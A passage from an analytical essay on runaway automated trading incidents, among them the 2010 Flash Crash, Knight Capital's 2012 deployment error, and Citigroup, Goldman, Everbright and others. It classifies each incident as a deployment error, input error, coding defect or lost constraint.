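The same study questioned whether CME's trading pause alone ended the fall. Reports of SPY trades began arriving late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labelled as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned partly because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues called this explanation preliminary, and the regulators' staff did not believe that data delays were the primary cause of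 the crash.

### Simulations of the sale

The crash of 6 May 2010 happened only once, so several teams have built artificial markets in which they can repeat it with different settings. Kang Gao and colleagues first published their simulation in *High-frequency financial market simulation and flash crash scenarios analysis* (2024). For each setting, they ran the market many times and recorded the median depth of the crash. Crashes stopped getting deeper once the seller's participation rate passed about 5%. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), a simulation study of liquidity crises, cites their simulation.

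Gao and colleagues also varied the other traders' behavior, according to the reprint by writedown. When long-term investors traded as often as market makers, the crash shrank to a small shock. Within the range of inventory limits the team considered realistic, crashes grew deeper as market makers' limits rose. This counts against reading Kirilenko and colleagues as showing that intermediaries simply needed more capacity. A firm that can hold more may also have more to sell when it reaches its limit.

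*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) studies the probability of a crash, whereas Gao and colleagues had studied its depth. Its simulated seller has two settings, a cap on the size of each order as a share of the last minute's volume and an average interval between orders. The probability of a crash was highly sensitive to both. The authors had no data from which to estimate the interval, so they chose ten seconds, which gave reasonable results in the model with the cap at 9%.

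If the 9% limit applies to each order, a seller that places six orders a minute can sell up to 54% of the previous minute's volume every minute. The staff, however, described 9% as the target for the algorithm's total rate of execution. Two programs that both "sell at 9%" can therefore sell at rates that differ sixfold, and a firm that approves a percentage without the interval it applies to has not fully specified how fast the program may sell.

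*Rock around the Clock* (2014) points to high-frequency trading rather than the seller. It simulated a market of slow and fast traders and counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within thirty minutes. Such crashes occurred only when high-frequency traders were present. This is consistent with the finding that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern on 6 May, because that pattern may be enough to make a market fragile. In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the risk of a crash similarly depended on the number of fast, liquidity-consuming traders per long-term investor.

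None of these models can show what would have happened on 6 May if the algorithm had been given a different instruction. But they weaken the case for treating the 9% setting as the decisive cause of the crash, because in Gao's model the presence of long-term buyers mattered at least as much as the algorithm's setting.

### Omission, choice or fragile market

No published evidence supports a deployment error or an input error. According to Compliance Week, the regulators' preliminary report found no evidence of a mistyped order or hacking. Waddell & Reed confirmed that its managers had meant to sell. FOW reported that the regulators first estimated the seller's share of trading at about 9%, which matches the algorithm's setting. The estimate is rough because FOW applied it to the whole hour from 2 p.m., and the algorithm ran for only a third of that hour. But nothing published suggests that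 the program departed from its instruction, and perfect execution would have produced much the same sale.

Some observers would blame the market instead. Ananth Madhavan's *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash* finds that measures of how widely trading was scattered across venues help explain the extreme price movements. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* stresses that the firms buying from the fund generally used similar algorithms, so they pulled back together. No firm in the E-mini market had to keep quoting prices. On this view, the fund happened to be the seller when the market's weakness came to light, and a floor in its order would have left the market vulnerable to another seller.

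Daly, by contrast, saw no systemic fault. In *The Telltale Trade*, he attributed the crash to an inopportune trade by someone who did not know how few buyers there were, and he questioned the use of a "fire-and-forget" algorithm for so large an order. Yet he also wrote that it could have happened to anyone, which comes close to conceding that the problem was structural, because a market in which any large seller could make the same mistake is fragile. The sale could have triggered the crash while the market's structure made it possible, so evidence for either explanation does not rule out the other.

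The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on both ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines that surpass human intelligence. He observed that simple programs can interact in unexpected ways. He also used the crash as an example of competent professionals basing an instruction on a normally sound assumption. They assumed that heavy trading means plenty of buyers, and the program kept applying that assumption after it had become false. Bostrom noted that automation also helped to end the crash, because CME had set up its pause in advance and no human could have reacted as quickly.

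Bostrom's second lesson explains how a working program could do harm, and the staff's warning that volume is an unreliable guide to liquidity supports it. But his account of the professionals' reasoning is conjecture. Waddell & Reed explained in its statement why it sold, but not why it chose that algorithm. A trader in a hurry might pick a volume rule because it finishes sooner in a busy market, without having any view about liquidity.

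The fund does seem to have been in a hurry. According to its statement, the managers feared that the European debt crisis would spread to the United States and "decided to reduce the funds' equity exposure quickly". A price floor could have prevented that. A floor 2% below the price at 2:41 would have stopped the sale before 2:45, with more than half of the order unfilled. As things turned out, the fund could have sold the rest at a better price within half an hour. But if the fall had been the start of a real financial crisis, the floor would have left the fund without most of its hedge when it needed one. Sales at 5% below the starting price were quite possibly inside C*, the set of actions the fund would have endorsed beforehand.

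The missing limit is more plausibly a cap on pace. At 850 contracts a minute, the fund could still have completed its hedge before the stock market closed, and its earlier sale shows that it knew how to sell slowly. Only the pace could make this a runaway incident, because the algorithm sold no more than the 75,000 contracts the fund intended to sell. In its statement, the firm did not call the pace a mistake and defended the trade as one the market should have absorbed. The managers' messages to the trading desk that afternoon might show whether "quickly" meant twenty minutes or the rest of the day.

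## Deployment errors and the Knight Capital loss

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of mostly unwanted trading. One of its eight order-routing servers was running code that Knight had meant to delete. Comparing the files on the eight servers would have revealed the mistake. What Knight intended for that server is not in doubt, whereas it is still uncertain what the fund's managers wanted on 6 May 2010.

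A deployment error is a difference between the code, settings or data live on any machine at a given moment and what the responsible people meant to have live there at that moment. Many such differences do no harm. To blame one for a loss, an investigator has to ask whether the firm would have avoided the loss if the intended code, settings and data had been live on every machine.

The test works only if d* means the version that people approved, not the results they hoped for. Otherwise every bug would count as a deployment error, since nobody hopes for a bug. When technicians correctly install an approved program that contains a mistake, d equals d* and the fault is a coding defect. When a firm installs new software in stages over a few days, d* during those days is the intended mix of old and new versions.

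### How live systems come to differ from the plan

In a partial rollout, technicians install a new version on some machines and miss others. The system then looks just like one midway through a staged installation, but everyone believes the work is finished.

Large software projects accumulate a lot of leftover code, which stays on live machines after a firm has stopped using it. Developers often put a new function behind a feature flag, a switch that turns the function on or off without reinstalling the software. They are supposed to remove the switch, and any code it has made redundant, once the function is established. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, counted 603 additions and 448 removals of flags over eight and a half years in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The median flag lasted 734 days there, compared with 185 days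 in GitLab, a platform for software developers. At the delivery company DoorDash, Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, reported 1,659 stale flags among more than 56,000. A flag counted as stale if the code still referred to it and nobody had changed it for 90 days, with a few exceptions.

Removing old flags is risky because a flag's default value in the source code may differ from its live value, so a developer who reads only the source can make the wrong behaviour permanent. DoorDash's AI agents therefore look up the live value, and an engineer confirms it before the agents edit anything. The agents produced usable changes for 45 of 50 flags, at an average cost of $4.79 each. At that price, clearing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000 in model fees. The company estimates that removing a flag by hand takes an engineer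 one to two hours. In the five failures, the agents removed most of the dead code but missed one or two calls in a long chain of function calls. These are one company's figures, and engineers still have to review every change, but leftover code is much cheaper to remove than it was in Knight's day.

Leftover code that a firm knowingly leaves in place is part of d*, so it is not a deployment error. Reusing a flag is also a design choice. The flag starts one function in the old version and a different one in the new version, which does no harm if all machines change version together. But if technicians miss a machine, turning on the flag starts the new function on the updated machines and the old function on the one they missed.

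A correct program can also trade on test data that has ended up in live use. A faulty rollback can restore an earlier version that is no longer safe, perhaps because something else has changed since it last ran. Knight had all of these problems between October 2011 and August 2012.

### From a retired function to a missed server

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settled order, gives the history from 2003. Knight's router, SMARS, handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. SMARS once had a function, Power Peg, for filling parent orders. A counter added up the shares as child orders traded, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled.

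Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the live servers, where a flag could still switch it on. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it in another application. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards, so it did not notice that the move had disabled the counter there.

In a simplified version of the stopping rule, the router should send another child order only while Q − F is above zero, where Q is the size of the parent order and F is the number of shares filled so far. An order for 1,000 shares in lots of 100 then ends after ten child orders. If F stays at zero however many shares trade, Q − F is always 1,000 and the router never stops. The SEC did not publish the code, but the router behaved as though F had stayed at zero.

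In July 2012 the SEC approved the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, which would offer better prices to small investors and was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new router code to take part. It planned to replace Power Peg with the new code and reuse Power Peg's flag to switch the new code on.

From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on the eight servers, a few at a time, but one technician failed to copy it to one server. No second technician checked the work. Knight had no written procedure requiring a check for this router, although other groups at the firm had written deployment procedures.

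Installing in stages normally exposes a fault on a few machines before it reaches the rest. It could hardly have helped here, because the exchange's scheme did not start until 1 August, and presumably no order carrying the reused flag reached the router before then.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some customers had sent orders for early trading under the new scheme, and between 8:01 and the open an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 e-mails about the router, with the error given as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem later.

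When trading began, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders for each parent order rapidly and without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to the router.

While processing 212 parent orders from small investors, the faulty code made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with an unwanted long position of $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a short position of $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

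Senior staff saw the positions building up at the open in an account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to any unfilled order. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed the limit within the first second. The monitoring program did not display the limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

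Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because new parent orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Many engineers would also have gone back to the old code. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, John Allspaw asked whether it should surprise anyone that staff who run into trouble after installing new code return to the last version that worked. The old version had been safe in July only because nobody switched Power Peg on, and by 1 August the incoming orders were switching it on. To make the old code safe again, Knight would also have had to stop those orders.

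The rollback is also hard to classify under the test for deployment errors. Technicians chose to restore the old code on the seven servers, so those servers were then running what the responsible people intended. Strictly, d equalled d* on those machines, and the further damage came from a defect in the restored code. It seems best to treat the rollback as a mistaken response to the incident, separate from the original deployment error. The SEC did not divide the loss between the minutes before and after the rollback, so each error's share of the loss is unknown.

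Knight Capital (2012) put the final cost at $461.1 million before tax, including related expenses. The firm's *Form 10-Q* (2012), a quarterly report to investors, shows that it held $365 million in cash and about $1.5 billion in equity at the end of June. The loss equaled almost a third of that equity, and customers and trading partners began to lose confidence. Within a week Knight raised $400 million by selling preferred shares, which it said investors could convert into about 267 million ordinary shares. Fewer than 98 million ordinary shares were outstanding, so full conversion would give those investors nearly three-quarters of the company.

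### Whether the rollout error explains the loss

Knight's case meets the test for a deployment error. The seven servers with the new code processed the new orders correctly, so the firm would almost certainly have avoided the loss if the eighth had also had that code. The comparison is unusually good because the servers belonged to the same firm and handled the same kind of order on the same morning, and the SEC's account gives no relevant difference between them except the installed version.

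However, if the counter had still worked in Power Peg, the eighth server would have run an obsolete function but stopped once each parent order was filled. Customers might have received slightly different prices, and someone would eventually have found the old code, but there would have been no flood of surplus orders. The runaway required all four of these conditions: a missed server, old code that could still run, a flag that switched it on, and a counter that no longer stopped it.

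People have blamed different things for Knight Capital's loss. Knight attributed the trouble to "the installation that day of trading software" in a filing reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). In their short account, Chandratre and Datar blame the reuse of an old flag. They also give $460 million as the value of the unintended trades, but that was the loss on them. When the SEC announced its $12 million penalty, it named two critical missteps: moving the counter in 2005 and installing the new software incompletely in 2012.

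J. R. Varma's blog post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (jrvarma.in) ranks the lack of a retest in 2005 as the worst of the failures and the lack of a second check on the installation in 2012 as probably the least serious. This ranking fits the consequences, since moving the counter turned what would have been a nuisance into a disaster. It fits the timing less well, because Power Peg sat on the live servers for seven years after Knight moved the counter and did no harm until the installation went wrong.

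A deployment error triggered the Knight incident. One of the conditions that enabled it to grow was a lost constraint, a limit that somebody had once specified but that no longer took effect. "Deployment error" is reasonable shorthand for how the incident began, but it doesn't explain why the incident became so large.

### Which correction would have been enough

The table shows the probable effect of each of several corrections on its own. The SEC wrote that a second check of the servers or proper use of the e-mails could have prevented the events of the day, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter. The other entries are inferences from the SEC's account.

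| Correction | Date | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Power Peg on retiring it | 2003 | Prevents the runaway, as there is no old code to start |
| Retest Power Peg and repair the counter | 2005 | Prevents the runaway, as each order stops when full |
| Give the new code a flag of its own | July 2012 | Prevents the runaway, as no order starts Power Peg |
| Have a second technician check all eight servers | July 2012 | Prevents the runaway if the check finds the missed server |
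| Investigate the e-mails | 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Prevents the runaway if staff find the right fault |
| Compare the router's outgoing orders with its incoming ones | In place beforehand | Stops the runaway soon after it starts |
| Stop all orders at a firm-wide capital limit | In place beforehand | Makes the loss smaller |
| Leave the new code on the seven correct servers | During the incident | Makes the loss smaller by an unknown amount |

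Reading the e-mails in time might not have prevented the loss. They named both the router and Power Peg, and they gave staff almost an hour and a half before the market opened. But staff might have responded as their colleagues did after the open, by removing the new code from the seven servers. If they had done that at 9 a.m., all eight servers would have been ready to run Power Peg when trading began.

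A capital limit could have prevented most of Knight's loss, but not the first unwanted trades, because it acts only once a position has grown. On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute, and the firm lost about 7 cents on each dollar of them. At those rates, a limit that blocked all orders at $500 million, a third of the firm's equity, would have taken effect in under four minutes and kept the loss to about $35 million. The $500 million figure is hypothetical, and a real limit would have had to leave room for the firm's ordinary business.

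One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. Knight also had a price control that kept a parent order within 9.5% of the best market price, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 parent orders were of this kind.

Varma disputed the need for more checks inside the router. He argued that in well-designed software, code called only by other code does not normally repeat earlier checks, just as a bank's programs do not ask for the customer's password again at every step. That argument would hold if the router only passed on orders that had already been checked. But Knight's router created the child orders itself, so the earlier checks covered only the 212 parent orders, which were fine.

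Allspaw objected more generally that saying what Knight's staff could have done describes a world that did not exist and does not explain why they acted as they did. He listed questions that the SEC's order leaves unanswered. What made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code? Had the e-mails appeared on earlier mornings, and did anyone trust them? What led the team to think that removing the new code would help? He wrote that without answers, readers should not treat the order as a post-mortem.

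He is right that the table doesn't explain anyone's conduct. If the installation tool reported success on all eight servers, a second technician looking at the same report might have made the same mistake. But to decide whether the rollout error was necessary for the loss, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the error. The behaviour of the seven correct servers provides evidence for that comparison.

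Not all of the corrections depend on hindsight. One of Allspaw's readers, who signed as JC, pointed out that the SEC had adopted a rule in 2010, well before the accident, requiring brokers to set capital limits on their orders. Allspaw replied that the rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and that ten firms would give ten different answers about what that means. That is a fair point about where to set the limit, but it does not excuse having no automatic firm-wide limit.

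### Test data in live use

Knight had made a different deployment error less than a year earlier. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data to rehearse disaster recovery. On Monday morning, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate automatic quotes (the prices at which it offers to buy and sell), and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

This case fits the definition better than the 2012 case. Going by the SEC's account, the program worked and only the data was wrong, so live data would have prevented the loss. Whether it was a runaway incident is less clear, because the SEC did not report how long the quoting lasted or what ended it.

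In response, Knight limited the system to market hours, altered it to stop quoting after a trade, and added a check for test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. The SEC found these changes too narrow because Knight had only tried to prevent the exact problem from recurring, and had not considered whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. The firm still had no general way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

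The criticism is fair, though the three changes were not equally narrow. The checklist item guards against one mistake on one kind of occasion. A program that stops quoting after a trade limits the damage from almost any bad price, whether it comes from test data, a typing error or a bug. That change was narrow only because Knight applied it to a single system. An equivalent control on the router would have stopped sending orders once the trades exceeded what the customer had asked for. Power Peg had lost that protection in 2005.

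Knight's wider reviews had a similar gap. When the firm assessed its compliance with the new rule on risk controls in 2011, it mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked. Staff did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, and later reviews did not cover whether Knight needed controls on unused code or on installing new code. Checking existing controls can reveal faults in them but is unlikely to reveal that others are missing.

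Allspaw regarded the SEC's use of earlier incidents as textbook hindsight, because people can always pick out warnings after a disaster. The test-data loss would not have led anyone to the eighth server, but it showed ten months before the disaster that a Knight system could trade on the wrong inputs and lose millions before anyone stopped it.

### Goldman Sachs's one-dollar options

On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mistaken orders to US options exchanges in less than an hour. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, here usually a company's shares, at a set price. Goldman used a program called a matching engine to pair its own offers to trade options with customers' orders. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, these offers were conditional on price, size and other terms, and Goldman intended them to stay inside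 the engine until a customer's order matched.

Goldman had switched to a new system the day before. The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error turned the conditional offers into live orders and priced them all at $1. The orders went to the exchanges before regular trading began. Goldman stopped creating orders and started cancelling them before the open, but about 1.5 million contracts still traded within minutes of the open. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reported that the orders were for options on shares and funds with ticker symbols beginning with I, J or K.

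With the intended settings, the offers would have stayed in the matching engine, so this too looks like a deployment error. The diagnosis is less certain than it is for Knight because the SEC's announcement does not explain whether someone installed a setting that differed from the approved one, or whether Goldman had approved a setting without understanding how it would affect the router. In the second case, d would equal d*, and the fault would lie in the design of the new system. Knight's seven correct servers show that its faulty deployment differed from the approved one, but there is no such comparison for Goldman.

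Goldman lost about $38 million. It could have lost $500 million, more than Knight, but the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on clearly erroneous trades. Knight got much less relief. The Trade reported that the New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. The likely reason is that a $1 price on thousands of options is an obvious mistake, while most of Knight's trades were at prices that looked plausible individually. Knight's error was far more expensive than Goldman's mainly because the exchanges gave Goldman more relief.

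Goldman also had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing orders when messages left too quickly, and they worked that morning. An employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the trading systems, repeatedly lifted the blocks before the open and for two minutes after it. According to The Star, he believed he had the authority to do so, and nobody objected. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) adds that nobody had told Mission Control that a new system had gone live the day before. Knowing this would have given the employee more reason to take the blocks seriously.

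## Input errors, coding defects and lost constraints

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed a number in the wrong box and ordered the sale of $444 billion. This was an input error rather than a deployment error or an omitted constraint, because the bank was running the programs it intended to run, and the sale the trader meant to make would have been harmless without any further limits.

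An input error occurs when a correctly installed system receives a wrong value for a single task. To attribute a loss to an input error, an investigator has to ask whether the harm would have disappeared if the system had received the intended value and everything else had stayed the same. A wrong setting is a deployment error because it applies to every order until someone corrects it.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

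A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader at the bank wanted to offset part of the resulting exposure by selling European shares. According to the FCA, a spreadsheet tool for working out the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly in the order management system, but typed 58 million in the box for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to roughly $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

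The screen had a field for checking the total, which multiplied the number of units by the index price at the previous close. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader, who expected to see 58 million, carried on without checking other fields that had the correct total. Leaving the field blank would have been safer, because nobody could have mistaken a blank for the right answer.

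At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible. The trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read the rest. One warning, which the PRA notes was at the bottom of the list, was triggered because the whole basket exceeded $100 million, but it could not show the total without price data. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them. A final window then correctly showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

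That last click makes it hard to blame the price feed alone. Traders on this desk may have grown used to closing such warnings. In November 2020, one of them had closed a warning that correctly described a fault in the order being sent. The trader explained that traders often received this warning because of problems with data and price limits.

The table follows the basket through the bank's systems.

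| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order management system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The three deductions leave $26 billion. The difference from the last row is $1.4 billion, which matches the amount the bank had already sold.

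The hard blocks stopped any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares of a single stock. They cut the basket by more than half but left it at over 3,000 times its intended size. A hard limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and London added one eleven days after the accident. The lack of this limit in London made the accident possible, but this is not a case of an omitted constraint, because the intended order would have done no harm without the limit.

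### Why the bank sold only $1.4 billion

The trader had chosen a VWAP algorithm, which follows a schedule based on the volumes of past days, and had given it the rest of the day to finish. Continental exchanges had roughly seven and a half hours of trading left. Selling $189 billion evenly over that time would have meant about $420 million a minute, or some $5.8 billion in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. The algorithm sold about a quarter of that, presumably because the bank's controls were suspending orders. Most of the suspensions seem to have come from a limit on the rate of messages, which was not designed to catch oversized baskets, since the PRA counted 234 alerts of that type.

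The schedule also hid the order's size, because other traders could see only the smaller child orders it was split into. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. An algorithm that followed live volume, like the one used in the Flash Crash, would probably have sold faster as trading grew heavier.

A slow schedule helps only if someone finds the mistake in time, and the staff responsible for monitoring did not. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave. The desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. It phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why European shares were falling. The trader discovered the error at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The risk system should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion from that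 trade, but it showed the bank $800 million short, and the short position was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10.

Citigroup lost $48 million, or about 3.4% of what it sold. At the same rate, selling the other $24.6 billion would have cost more than $800 million.

### Mizuho and Fubon

A similar mistake can cost far more when no algorithm spreads out the order. On 8 December 2005, a trader at the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share in J-Com, a company making its stock market debut, for 610,000 yen, but instead offered 610,000 shares at 1 yen each. *光大乌龙指*, an article on trading errors by Ouyang Liangyi, a finance scholar at Peking University, puts the number of J-Com shares in circulation at 14,500, so Mizuho had offered to sell about 42 times that number. Buying back the shares it had sold cost the broker 40 billion yen,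 then more than $300 million.

A limit on the order's stated value would not have caught the mistake, because one share at 610,000 yen and 610,000 shares at 1 yen both come to 610,000 yen. Mizuho needed a check that compared the order's price with the market price or its quantity with the number of shares in existence. The case is an input error but not strictly a runaway incident, because one order caused the damage and no program kept producing more.

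In June 2005, a trader at Fubon Securities in Taiwan entered an order for 80 million as 8 billion and bought 282 stocks at the highest prices the exchange allowed. Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16*, which compares this case with Mizuho's and several others, explains that exchanges can spot a wrong price fairly easily, but a quantity that looks wrong may be a real order from a large investor. This helps explain why Fubon's trades stood, as did those from a mistaken order by the Indian broker Emkay in 2012. But Mizuho's trades also stood, even though its price of 1 yen was plainly wrong. Whether mistaken trades are cancelled evidently depends on local rules as well as on how obvious the error is.

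### Coding defects

A coding defect is a mistake in an approved, correctly installed program. Comparing files across servers does not reveal it, because every server has the approved version. The values staff enter may also all be correct. Investigators can identify a coding defect by asking whether a program that followed its specification would have avoided the harm, given the same inputs.

On 16 August 2013, the Chinese broker Everbright Securities sent orders for 23.4 billion yuan ($3.83 billion) of shares to the Shanghai exchange, although the trader responsible had a limit of 80 million yuan for the day. Everbright was trying to profit from small gaps between the price of an exchange-traded fund and the prices of the shares in it. When the fund is more expensive, a trader can buy the shares, exchange them for units of the fund and sell the units.

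According to Ouyang, the trader wanted to reissue an order and asked a programmer how the "resend" function worked. The programmer demonstrated it by pressing the button. The command was to buy 24 individual stocks, but the program called the wrong function and ordered 24 whole baskets of stocks, each worth about 1 billion yuan. That total is roughly consistent with the 23.4 billion yuan that Everbright ordered.

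*内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, Zhang's teaching case on internal controls, reproduces Everbright's own account. The program generated 26,082 unintended orders in two seconds. They reached the exchange because of a second fault in the part of the system that sent orders, which did not properly check market orders against available funds. The exchange accepted the orders because each met its rules on price and size. The main Shanghai index rose 5.96% within two minutes, and Everbright ended up buying 7.27 billion yuan of shares. Its orders could trade only at the five best prices on offer, with any remainder cancelled, which helps to explain why it did not buy more.

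The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) found no operator error in its initial investigation, although many people in China called this a "fat finger" error, the market's term for a trader's typing mistake. WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe* quotes the regulator as blaming "program call errors and quota control failure". Ouyang nevertheless considers the accident mainly a human error, because executives had left the department outside the firm's risk controls and nobody had tested the resend function. He may be right about who was responsible, but the fault that started the buying was in the code, because a correct program would have bought 24 stocks when the programmer pressed the button.

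Zhang cites press reports that Everbright's programmers altered the trading system on the night after the accident, possibly to shift the blame to the company that had supplied part of it. Investigators may therefore have had to reconstruct the program that ran that morning. If so, the exact location of the fault is less certain than the size and timing of the orders, which do not depend on the reconstruction.

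A defect can also remain in use after a firm has discovered it. On 28 October 2009, a system at the trading firm Infinium Capital Management placed an order to sell 136 futures contracts on the Nasdaq 100 share index. It then kept raising the quantity and lowering the price to match the best bid, so each change led to an immediate sale. In about seven seconds, this order and some 55 others sold 6,958 contracts, at prices that fell by 1.6%. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011), the same system had malfunctioned similarly three weeks earlier. Infinium had responded only by telling its traders verbally to disable the function until a repair was ready.

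The first malfunction looks like a coding defect. The verbal instruction shows that Infinium meant the function to be off afterwards, but it was running on 28 October because nobody had made sure it was off. Although the defect determined what the system did once it was running, the second accident meets the test for a deployment error because the live setting differed from the intended one, and the intended one would have prevented the sales.

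### Whether rushed testing makes a defect a deployment error

The CSRC concluded that Everbright had missed the flaws because it tested too little. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reported that the firm had begun designing the system only in June and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days. The supplier, however, claimed about a year of research, development and testing. The accounts may be compatible, because the supplier had built the part that sent orders to the exchange, while Everbright had designed the part that generated them.

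Everbright installed the version it meant to install. It was unwise to use the system so soon, but the live version, d, was still the version people had approved, d*. Inadequate testing and deployment errors are different faults that need different remedies. A second technician comparing Everbright's servers with the approved files would have found nothing wrong, whereas a test of the resend button might well have revealed the bug.

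Skipping a test changes the diagnosis if the firm had made approval depend on that test. Infinium's three-phase testing procedure included simulated trading and six to eight weeks of back-testing (running a strategy on past market data). On 3 February 2010, the firm ran a new strategy in the live market after one or two hours of back-testing. The developer had written the final version the night before. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011), the strategy entered 6,767 orders for crude oil futures, each for one contract, in about three seconds. If the firm's rule was that no strategy could go live without passing all three phases, then the responsible people had not approved this version, and d differed from d*. If a manager with the authority to waive the rule had done so, d equalled d*.

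Tested programs can still have defects. In January 2010, a system at another firm, Blue Fire Capital, bought and sold about 200,000 contracts on the S&P 500 index in two seconds, almost all of them with itself. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2012) against the firm, Blue Fire had tested the system before deploying it. The system shut down only after sending about 1,600 orders that the exchange rejected as too large. Blue Fire's managers did not know whether the program contained certain pre-trade controls. The notice does not describe the tests, so they may have been superficial, but the case shows that knowing whether a program was tested is not enough to diagnose its fault.

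### Lost constraints

A lost constraint is a limit that people specified but no longer takes effect because a code change, a bug or a lost instruction has disabled it. Knight's disabled share counter is an example. The harm looks like that of an omitted constraint, since in both cases the system runs without a limit that would have protected someone. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence that the limit was once part of the specification, such as a design document, a setting or a record of the limit working. The investigator must then ask whether the limit would have prevented the harm if it had still worked.

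The failure at the investment manager AXA Rosenberg was slower and involved no burst of unwanted orders. The firm managed clients' money with a quantitative model, a program that selects investments by formula. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud* summarises the SEC's February 2011 findings. An error in the model's code had disabled one of its key risk-management components. The SEC put investors' losses at $217 million, and the firm agreed to pay them that amount and to pay a $25 million penalty.

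An invented example shows how such an error can have the same effect as an omission. Suppose a program chooses w, the share of a fund to invest in one industry, from 0 to 1. It maximises

4w − 10w²

where 4w is the expected gain and 10w² is a penalty for risk. The best choice is w = 0.2, or a fifth of the fund. If a bug sets the penalty to zero, the program maximises 4w and puts the entire fund into the industry. It would have made the same choice if nobody had ever specified a penalty.

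The resulting portfolio alone is not enough to tell whether a penalty was left out of the specification or disabled by a bug. A careful reader of the specification can notice the omission, but finding the bug requires running the program in conditions where the penalty should change the result and checking that it does.

Senior managers learned of the error in June 2009. SEC (2011) charged Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder who had developed the model, with telling others to keep quiet about the error and not to fix it immediately. From June 2009 on, people at the firm knowingly ran the model without its full risk controls. Their clients had not agreed to this, so the model was still operating outside C*, the set of actions that the people whose money it managed would have endorsed. But the bug alone no longer explains why the harm continued.

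Disabled limits are hard to notice because they also stop producing alerts. In January 2021, Citigroup's business staff asked its technicians to switch off some checks in its order router that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also switched off three other controls, including one that stopped duplicate orders. In May, while handling a client's order for a single stock, the router began sending about 600 child orders a second. An exchange noticed, and the bank's staff cancelled the parent order by 2:45 p.m., after 1,066,493 child orders. At that rate, the router had been sending them for about half an hour. The bank's monitoring staff had missed the problem because the disabled control sent no alert.

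According to the PRA, Citigroup's internal investigation found that the disabled control was the root cause. That can only be part of the explanation, because disabling a check for duplicates lets them go out but does not create them, and the PRA does not identify in its account what did. The lost constraint clearly allowed the incident to grow, but another fault probably triggered it.

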